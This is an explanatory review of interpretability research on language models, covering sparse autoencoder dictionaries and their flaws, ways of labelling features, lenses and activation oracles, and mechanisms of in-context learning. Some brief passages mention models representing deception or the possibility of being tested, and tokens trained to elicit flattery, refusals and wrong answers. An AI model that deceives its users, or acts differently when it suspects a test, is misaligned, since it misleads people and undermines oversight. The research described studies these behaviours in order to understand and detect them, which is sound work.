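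The researchers tested whether entries are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and represented each direction with about four of them. It broke down the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

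SAEs form compound entries because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. Let b and s be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", both active with strength 1. Two separate entries give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry for "blue square", with direction (b + s)/√2, gives exactly the same activation at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn the six properties, while a large one might learn all nine combinations.

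Likewise, a large enough SAE might list 10,000 colour-object pairs for the model with 100 colours and 100 objects, although the model uses only 200 features. Finding more entries with each larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has more features. It isn't evidence that the model doesn't have them, since many of the new entries that Leask and colleagues found contained new information.

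They leave open whether a canonical set exists that another method could find. Their experiments covered two fairly small models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the "Einstein" entry may contain something particular to Einstein that the list of parts leaves out.

### General features with holes

Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Anyone who needs a feature for the letter can use both. They also identified absorption, which is harder to notice because a general entry appears to track a concept but fails on particular cases.

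One entry in the dictionary of an SAE for the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". The dictionary had a separate entry for the word "short", whose direction also contained some of the "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as similar to that direction as the main entry was, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main entry would have been, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

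To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set the "short" entry to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. The model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction, setting the entry to zero had no significant effect, so the specific entry had taken over the general one's function.

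The sparsity penalty again causes this. Since "short" always starts with S, one combined entry can replace two and reduce the penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE merged their directions into one entry and turned off the general entry only when both occurred.

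Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity was not enough to prevent it. Researchers have since proposed changes to training. The method in *C²R* (2026) penalises spreading one feature over several redundant entries, and the one in *Tree SAE* (2026) learns general and specific features as a hierarchy. Absorption is not specific to language, since categories are also nested outside language, as beagles are within dogs. It comes from a method that assumes features occur independently, and a better method might remove it.

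### What dictionaries leave out

An SAE reconstructs a model's activations only approximately. The three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. If the unexplained part consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, the error should approach zero as the dictionary grows.

The measurements so far suggest otherwise. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and co-authors fitted to the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

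U(N) = 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

Here N is the number of entries in the dictionary. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 entries, 22% for about a million, and never less than 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone tested, and Shi and colleagues point out that it does not rule out a method that reduces the error further. But larger dictionaries tend to do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, which would be surprising if the error came from a random assortment of missing features.

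A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may overcount a model's features because some features are not straight directions. The days of the week form a circle in GPT-2's activations, and one model's count of characters lies along a curve. A sparse autoencoder can approximate a curve with many straight directions, each covering a short stretch. The dictionary then lists dozens of entries for what may be a single feature with many values.

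Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether such shapes explain the error. They analysed 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and measured how strongly each layer's activations curve and along how many dimensions they vary locally. Together, these measures predicted how much a layer benefits from a larger dictionary, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other on held-out blocks of layers. Predictions based only on a layer's depth did worse.

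In real models curvature and dimension tend to rise together, so the researchers also built 150 artificial surfaces to vary the two separately. Dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. It is still unknown whether some error would remain in real models if the dictionary had unlimited entries.

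Curves could also use up entries that rare concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as allocating a limited number of entries among features. If covering a common curve more finely keeps reducing the error by more than representing the next rare feature would, most new entries go to the curve. They couldn't determine whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of features. On some artificial curves their SAEs soon stopped adding entries, and the problem would not arise if SAEs did the same on real ones.

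Unexplained variance is also a poor measure of how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and co-authors isolated the part of a concept's activation most closely tied to the words the model is likely to produce. This part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the activation did so in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

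The reverse also occurs. Another experiment they describe, by Braun and co-authors, examined the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Changing it had no effect on the model's function after the first token. An ordinary SAE nevertheless used 593 entries for it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. The length of a catalogue thus depends partly on what the SAE was trained to preserve.

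### Finite models, image encoders and the purpose of a catalogue

A trained model has a finite number of weights, so its list of features must be finite too, but the limit is too large to be of much practical help. Shi and colleagues give a bound for activations. If an activation consists of m numbers, each between −R and R and distinguishable in steps of δ, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m different activations. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers at each position, so even with only 256 distinguishable levels for each number, the bound has more than 5,500 digits.

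That bound counts whole activations, which combine features, but the limits on the number of features are also loose. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Garg and co-authors on how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read every feature in it. The required width grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A model could therefore have an enormous number of features as long as few are active together. The LessWrong post mentions theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can "know" grows roughly with the square of its width. A width of 12,000 would give 144 million, though the true number could be a large or small multiple of that.

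Some image encoders also represent an open-ended range of concepts, because they learn from captions instead of fixed labels. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions, and a caption can mention almost anything. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and Templeton and colleagues found that their SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. The number of concepts a model represents seems to depend on how much of the world it has to cover. A language model trained only on weather reports might need fewer than CLIP.

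A complete catalogue may also be unnecessary. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. A probe may work better than any dictionary for a concept that researchers can name in advance. Chanin and colleagues found that simple linear probes identified first letters better than the entries of any SAE they tested. Templeton and colleagues had less success with probes, but they built them from only a few examples.

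A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for, but a broad dictionary can reveal others. Using an SAE, Templeton and colleagues found an "internal conflict" feature that they had not expected to be active in one of their examples of deception. An incomplete dictionary can reveal such a feature, but showing that a model has no feature of a certain kind requires a dictionary that is complete at least for the concepts in question. Even the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had no entry for about 40% of the London boroughs, although the model could name them all.

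## Putting a language model's concepts into words

Even a complete dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would only list numbered directions, and researchers would still have to describe what each one represents. They could isolate a direction, show by intervention that it affects the output, and still have no word for it, because training does not require a network's features to match categories that people have named.

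### Concepts without a name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Even when a model seems to have a familiar concept, they expect it to differ from the human one on closer inspection. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked positive and negative sentiment reasonably well, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, so that people don't assume it matches human judgements of sentiment in untested cases.

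Their best examples of unfamiliar concepts come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind the move is still unknown. Schut and co-authors later extracted concepts that went beyond human play from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So a network can have a useful concept that experts lack, and experts can sometimes learn it. But neither program is a language model, so these cases don't show that language makes the problem worse.

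One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe a new concept by combining them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to use. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they could hardly talk about houseboats or courthouses. The claim is therefore only that people lack short names for a model's concepts, which is more modest than the paper's title suggests.

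Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts, since models have steadily improved at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once machines outperform people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do. Neither side has measurements that settle the question.

### Teaching a model a new word

Their proposed remedy is to invent words, or neologisms, that people and models can both use. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They added a token to its vocabulary and used it to fill the blank in prompts like "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer". For each concept, they took 700 questions and had a stronger model write answers that showed the concept, such as single-sentence answers. They then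 used gradient descent to adjust the new token's embedding so that those answers became more likely than Gemma's usual ones. They kept all other weights fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new token.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the token meant. Gemma had never seen a definition, so its answer could easily be an invention. To check, they replaced the token in the prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. They call this plug-in evaluation, and its score is

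gap closed = (x − base) / (target − base)

Here x is the measurement when the prompt includes the description, "base" is the measurement for Gemma's ordinary answers, and "target" is the measurement for the training answers.

In an early experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the token that stood for single-sentence answers. This seemed wrong, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have a similar effect on models but seem unrelated when people read them.

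They then tested seven concepts systematically:

| Concept | New token | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

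The long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens, but they were partly Gemini 2.5 Flash's work. Gemma answered twelve questions about each token, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could therefore infer a concept from the way Gemma wrote, even if Gemma never described it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may simply have used more often in its answers.

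Gemma's synonyms for the trained tokens probably reflect the word each token started from at least as much as what the token learned. Training for the "like" token started from the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The token for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

All seven concepts also had names before the experiment began. Hewitt and colleagues did train one token for a property with no everyday name, which an answer has when a stronger Gemini model assigns it a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the token, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. People can use the token to ask for the property without necessarily understanding it.

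An experiment in the earlier paper came closer to teaching people something about a model. The researchers trained a token on the answers that Gemma itself rated highest, then asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word. Gemma refused. It turned out to rate refusals lowest, so the token had captured part of what Gemma rates as good. In a blog post about both papers, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt writes that it is not yet known under what conditions models can describe such tokens.

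### Labels written by another model

Training a token for each of several million SAE entries would be slow, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods. Most follow a 2023 project at OpenAI, in which Bills and co-authors gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 proposed a label such as "legal clauses". To score the label, they gave a language model only the label and a text, and it predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

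A low score can mean that the label is poor or that the model predicting the activations is bad at its task. It can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic, in which case no short label would fit. This is one reason researchers now label SAE entries instead of neurons.

High scores can also mislead, depending on the test passages. Suppose a neuron is active only on the phrase "come and go", but its label is "the word 'go'". On a test with 10 passages that contain the phrase and 60 without the word "go", the label classifies all 70 correctly. If researchers add 30 passages that use "go" in other phrases, such as "go home", the label fits 40 passages, but the neuron is active on only 10 of them. Some newer scoring methods include passages like the added ones.

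Even a label that perfectly predicts when a feature activates may leave out how the feature affects the model's output. To check for this, researchers activate the feature artificially and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. Feldhus and Kopf consider these tests the most rigorous, but note that most automated scores are still correlational. They also report that labels are often too broad and vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. Human raters can judge whether a label is plausible, but plausible labels are not always faithful to what the model computes. Feldhus and Kopf also ask whether the models that write labels favour simple concepts, such as names of cities, over relations, such as agreement between subject and verb. If so, a labelled dictionary would make a model seem to represent topics more, and relations less, than it does.

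Image models have the same problem. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, had GPT-4.1 label SAE features of vision models trained on general photographs or tissue slides, then use each label to predict which new images would activate the feature. The best settings reached F1 scores of about 67% for artificial faces, 70% for tissue slides and 71% for satellite images, where chance is 50%. For facial attributes with known names, the generated labels scored 85.2% and the true names 88.2%. So the procedure works well when a concept has a name and researchers have located it accurately.

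One of their examples shows how the strongest activations can mislead. A feature for unusually pale staining of tissue was most active on empty slides. Empty slides are pale, but a model that sees only these will probably miss the medical concept. Labels improved for tissue and satellite images when the examples included more moderate activations.

### Reading activations as words

Language models have one clear advantage, which is that the logit lens can express their activations as scores for tokens. For an activation h from partway through the network, it computes

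lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

W is the output matrix, and "norm" rescales the vector as the model does before its final step. The lens works best in late layers. Earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction, in which case the output matrix produces unrelated tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens:

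lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

J is a matrix that estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. The researchers average these effects over 1,000 prompts because a concept may have an unusual effect in a single prompt, and they want to know which words an activation generally makes more likely. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

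When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. The lens, however, showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, it showed that the model had detected a bug in code or represented the possibility that it was being tested. When they suppressed the representations the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. They compare this to the global workspace theory of the human mind, in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

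Their results also show that most of the model's features lie outside the part of the activation the lens can read, and that the lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The standard version can only read concepts that correspond to one token. The lens therefore gives researchers a readable summary of an influential part of the activation, but not a full list of what the activation represents.

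Language can even help interpret images, although there is no ready-made dictionary of image patches. Engineers can make a language model accept images by training a small network to convert an image encoder's output into vectors the model can process. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, studied 15 such models. They ran each language model on about three million image captions and stored its activations at every word. For each image patch, they looked up the stored activations most similar to the patch's own. For instance, a patch showing a tall building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

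On average, 68% of patches were interpretable by this method, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the input embeddings. The logit lens had made the patches seem far less readable than they are. But the criterion was generous, since a patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that just one of its five closest words fit, even if that word named something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5's verdicts agreed substantially with those of human judges. The experiment covers patches only after they have entered a language model, so it doesn't show that the features of a separate image classifier would be as easy to name.

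### Reading activations as sentences

A single word is often too ambiguous to describe a language model's concept. "Russian" could mean that a text is in Russian, that it mentions Russia, or that the user seems to be from there. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in full sentences.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives a question in ordinary English along with the other model's activations, which the software adds to the oracle's own at reserved positions in the prompt. It could answer kinds of questions quite unlike those in its training. Its answers also included information that a model had acquired through fine-tuning and that was not in the prompt.

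A correct answer does not always show what the original model represented. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. For example, an oracle asked whether the user is a doctor could recover the words "my patients" and infer the answer, even if the original model never represented the user's profession. A missing answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words. Oracles also often answer when their confidence is low, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

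Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can train them on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two models. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second turns the text back into an activation R(z). Training both models reduces the average of

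‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation. At that stage they typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after further training 60 to 80%.

The researchers tested whether the explanations describe something that Claude Opus 4.6 uses. They had the model complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended its next line with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the residual stream. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

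The same explanation also misquoted the first line as "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often get details wrong but usually get the theme right, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that false claims did not become rarer with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced them by changing the method, for instance by using activations from several layers and positions. They also found that long training can make the explanations worse for some kinds of auditing, even though all their evaluations improved at first.

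The training objective may be part of the reason. The second model consists of the early and middle layers of the model under study, so a text that merely resembles the original prompt will tend to produce a similar activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection, that such text identifies an activation but does not explain it. The objective also doesn't require people to understand the words as the second model does. For example, "lack" worked as an instruction for brevity, but no person would have read it that way.

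The explanations can still be useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They could confirm the cause in the data without relying on the explanations.

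### When familiar words mislead

A commenter on Joseph's post about vision models worried that language seems easier to understand than it is. Researchers often pick a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the part of the model that handles it. They tend to call a feature interpretable if it fits a category they know. Other features may look like failures of the method or oddities of the model, although unfamiliar categories could be part of what makes language models so capable. People have fewer established categories for what they see in pictures, so the commenter hoped researchers would learn how to handle unnamed concepts by studying image models.

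The commenter offered this as a hunch, and it would be hard to test with current methods. A familiar but wrong label should predict activations poorly, at least if the test includes near misses. But a low score doesn't show whether the feature is an unfamiliar concept, a mixture of several familiar ones, or an ordinary concept with a badly written label.

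## How the prompt changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

Even if researchers had found every feature of a language model and labelled each one correctly, they would still have to explain why the same word leads to different outputs in different prompts. Given "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, France:", a capable model continues with "Paris", but given "Italy: Italian, Japan: Japanese, France:", it continues with "French". The weights are the same in both cases, and two examples are enough to switch the task.

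In-context learning, in which the prompt changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, seems to undermine interpretation in two ways. If a prompt can give the model a new task, understanding the weights doesn't appear to be enough to predict what it will do. An explanation worked out on one prompt may also fail on the next. InceptionV1 posed neither problem, because it sorts every image into the same fixed set of classes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) draws the practical safety conclusion that a model's behaviour is harder to predict once it has read a long text.

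### A prompt as a change of weights

The argument can be put in exact mathematical terms. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compared two runs of a transformer block on the same token, one with a prompt before it and one without. Let a be the output of the attention layer without the prompt, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. Changing W by

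ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The MLP with changed weights and no prompt therefore computes exactly what the original MLP computes with the prompt. If a, a′ and W were single numbers, say 2, 3 and 4, the original would compute 4 × 3 = 12, and the changed weight would be 6, since 6 × 2 = 12.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the kinds of block used in current models. In tests on Gemma 3 with text and image prompts, the model with altered weights and no prompt reproduced the original model's prompted outputs almost perfectly.

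So a prompt can have the same effect as different weights. But this equivalence is little help in understanding learning, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. The weight change also depends on the token. In the example with single numbers, a token with a = 1 and a′ = 3 would need a weight of 12 instead of 6, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the changes for every token the model generated. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes ΔW. The formula describes the effect of a prompt after the fact and doesn't explain how the model works out the task from two examples. Researchers have to look at the activations to explain that.

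### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism completes repeated sequences. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat".

Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the other head, which Olsson and colleagues call an induction head, attends to the position that follows the earlier "cat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. One layer isn't enough in an ordinary transformer, because an attention score depends only on what the two positions contain, and "sat" on its own contains nothing about the word before it.

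Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th, which shows how much the additional context helps. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same short period that induction heads formed, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average.

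Two interventions suggest that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. The researchers changed the architecture so that each position's key could include the previous token's key, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do. They also removed heads from small trained models. In models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

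For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers only correlational evidence and some striking examples. One head in a model with 13 billion parameters was shown lines such as "April fish", each followed by a number that stood for its pattern, in this case a month and an animal. At "January bird", the head attended mostly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although "grey bird" shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct lines. The head also copied random sequences, so it met the narrow definition of an induction head even though it could match more abstract patterns. Another such head helped to translate between English, French and German.

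### Function vectors

Copying can't fully explain the capitals example, because "Paris" isn't in the prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies which found that some attention heads write a description of the task, called a task vector or function vector, into the last position of the prompt.

To find the heads, Todd and co-authors ran a model on prompts with correct examples and on prompts whose examples they had shuffled so that inputs no longer matched outputs. They then copied one head's output at a time from a correct prompt into a shuffled one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Combining the outputs of the most effective heads gives a function vector. When researchers insert the vector for capitals into a prompt containing only a country, the model tends to answer with the capital. Erasing such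 vectors prevents in-context learning. Bakalova and colleagues also cite a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, in which the heads that produce function vectors mattered more for in-context learning than induction heads did.

This weakens the argument that a task set by the prompt is inaccessible to researchers. The prompt sets the task, but within the forward pass the task becomes an activation that researchers can locate, copy and remove with ordinary interchange interventions. However, a function vector doesn't show how the model derived the task from the examples, and it may matter less for some tasks. According to Bakalova and colleagues, Cho and co-authors propose that when a model classifies texts, for instance by sentiment, it looks for examples similar to the new text and copies their labels.

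### How Gemma-2 combines examples

Bakalova and colleagues traced how information from the examples in a prompt reaches the prompt's last position. They tested Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Each prompt contained three or ten examples followed by a new input.

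They cut connections between positions. To cut the connection from "Italy" to "Rome", for example, they replaced the keys and values that "Rome" receives from "Italy", in all layers and heads, with those from a prompt of random words, and left everything else unchanged. This let them cut all but a few chosen connections and test whether the model still performed the task.

The simplest hypothesis is that the model works out the task separately at each example and combines the results at the end. This would require connections from each example's input to its output, from all the outputs to the last position, and from the new input to the last position. With only these connections, Gemma-2 2B kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. Performance recovered once the researchers restored some connections between examples. With ten examples,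 the resulting circuits reached at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. The connections chosen on the 2B model were also enough to reach this level in the 9B and 27B versions.

In the lower layers, later examples first receive information from earlier ones, a step Bakalova and colleagues call contextualisation. In the middle and upper layers, the last position then aggregates the results, largely through the heads that produce function vectors.

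The researchers then varied what each connection carried. Replacing the examples' contribution to the last position with that of other countries and their correct capitals made no difference, so this connection carries information about the task rather than the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "France, London" destroyed performance. On the task of matching athletes to sports, however, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs, so there it evidently needs only the information that the answer should be a sport.

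A further experiment bears on whether an explanation carries over from one prompt to another. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the past tense, so an example like "put, put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model was still right 95% of the time. The simple circuit without connections between examples fell from 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts to 56%, and mostly copied. Connecting neighbouring examples raised its accuracy only to 68%. Reaching 90% required a wider set of connections, some of them running through the separators between words.

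Studying only the ordinary prompts would have produced a nearly complete explanation that failed on the ambiguous ones. The researchers found that the model's correct answers depended on the unambiguous examples, which helped only if the model had processed them alongside the ambiguous ones. When the researchers replaced the activations for these unambiguous examples with activations from a prompt where every example was unambiguous, accuracy dropped drastically. So the model represents an unambiguous example differently when ambiguous ones surround it.

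The study covers one family of models and five tasks that Gemma does well. It identifies which positions exchange information, but not what the individual heads and MLPs compute.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A more ambitious account holds that the model trains a small model of its own while it reads the prompt. The simplest case is a prompt that lists pairs of numbers. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, and suppose that the small model is y = wx with w = 0 at the start. Its error on the examples is

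L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the derivative of L at w = 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. Gradient descent with step size 0.2 changes w to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The prediction for the query is then 2 × 3 = 6, which continues the pattern.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can do the same calculation in one pass, provided that it is linear, meaning that it leaves out the softmax. Each example is one token. Its key is x, its value is −y, and the query is 3:

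| Example | Key | Value | Key × query | Key × query × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The sum is −30. The layer's output matrix multiplies it by 0.2, which gives −6, and a final step reverses the sign. The answer is 6 again, although no weight in the layer has changed and the number w = 2 is not stored anywhere.

To test whether training produces a layer that works this way, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random problems of this kind, with ten examples each and inputs of ten numbers. Its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the ones they had constructed by hand, and the error stayed the same.

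Like gradient descent, the trained layer also got worse when the inputs were larger than in training. A step size of 0.2 suits the numbers in the example above, but with (1, 2) and (3, 6) it would give w = 4 and a prediction of 12. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described the deeper models well.

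In ordinary text, an input and its output are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found signs that a two-layer model first copies neighbouring tokens together and then takes one step of gradient descent. The copying resembles the first half of an induction circuit. They hypothesised that language models learn in context in a similar way, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of that complex process.

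*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gave several reasons for doubt. The regression models were trained on the same kind of prompt used to test them, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. The construction needs key and query matrices that are over 99.99% zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The factor 0.2 also has to change with the number of examples, and the construction doesn't explain how a model would adjust it.

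Changing the order of the examples tests the equivalence more directly. In the worked case, swapping the two examples leaves the sum at −30, and gradient descent on a whole batch never depends on order, but a language model's predictions do. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, and its predictions varied with the order in a way that the predictions of a model fine-tuned by gradient descent did not. Prompting and fine-tuning also changed the model's output probabilities differently. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis for real language models.

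Gemma-2 also differs from the construction in how it weights the examples. In the construction, attention scores depend on how the examples' inputs relate to the query, so the second example in the table above gets twice the score of the first. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries behind Gemma-2's aggregating attention with those from other prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed. On these five tasks, the last position doesn't attend more to examples that resemble the new input.

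Dherin and colleagues also describe their weight changes as gradient descent, with one step per token of the prompt. They acknowledge that this form follows from the algebra, since any sequence of added changes can be written that way. The gradient-descent account is therefore well supported for small models trained on regression, but unproven for language models.

### A fixed procedure for learning

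There is a good reply to the claim that the weights don't settle what a model will do. The weights are fixed, so the way the output depends on the prompt is fixed too. The one-layer regression model illustrates this. For any list of examples and any query x, it predicts

0.2 × (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) × x

This formula describes its behaviour on every prompt, including prompts that set up tasks nobody has tried. Similarly, an induction head's rule applies whatever A and B are, so researchers who understand the rule can predict what the head will do with a newly invented word.

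On this view, the prompt is part of the input, and a complete explanation of a language model need not list every prompt, just as a complete explanation of a curve detector doesn't list the photographs it will encounter. In-context learning does change the kind of explanation researchers need, because they have to explain how the model learns a task as well as how it performs one. Studying a single prompt may show them only the result of the learning.

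The reply is convincing in principle, but how useful it is in practice depends on whether the procedure is simple enough to describe. The regression model has one formula, whereas Gemma-2 needed different connections for different tasks, and more of them when the examples were ambiguous. A language model might have many partly overlapping procedures, and researchers would then also have to explain what determines which ones a given prompt activates.

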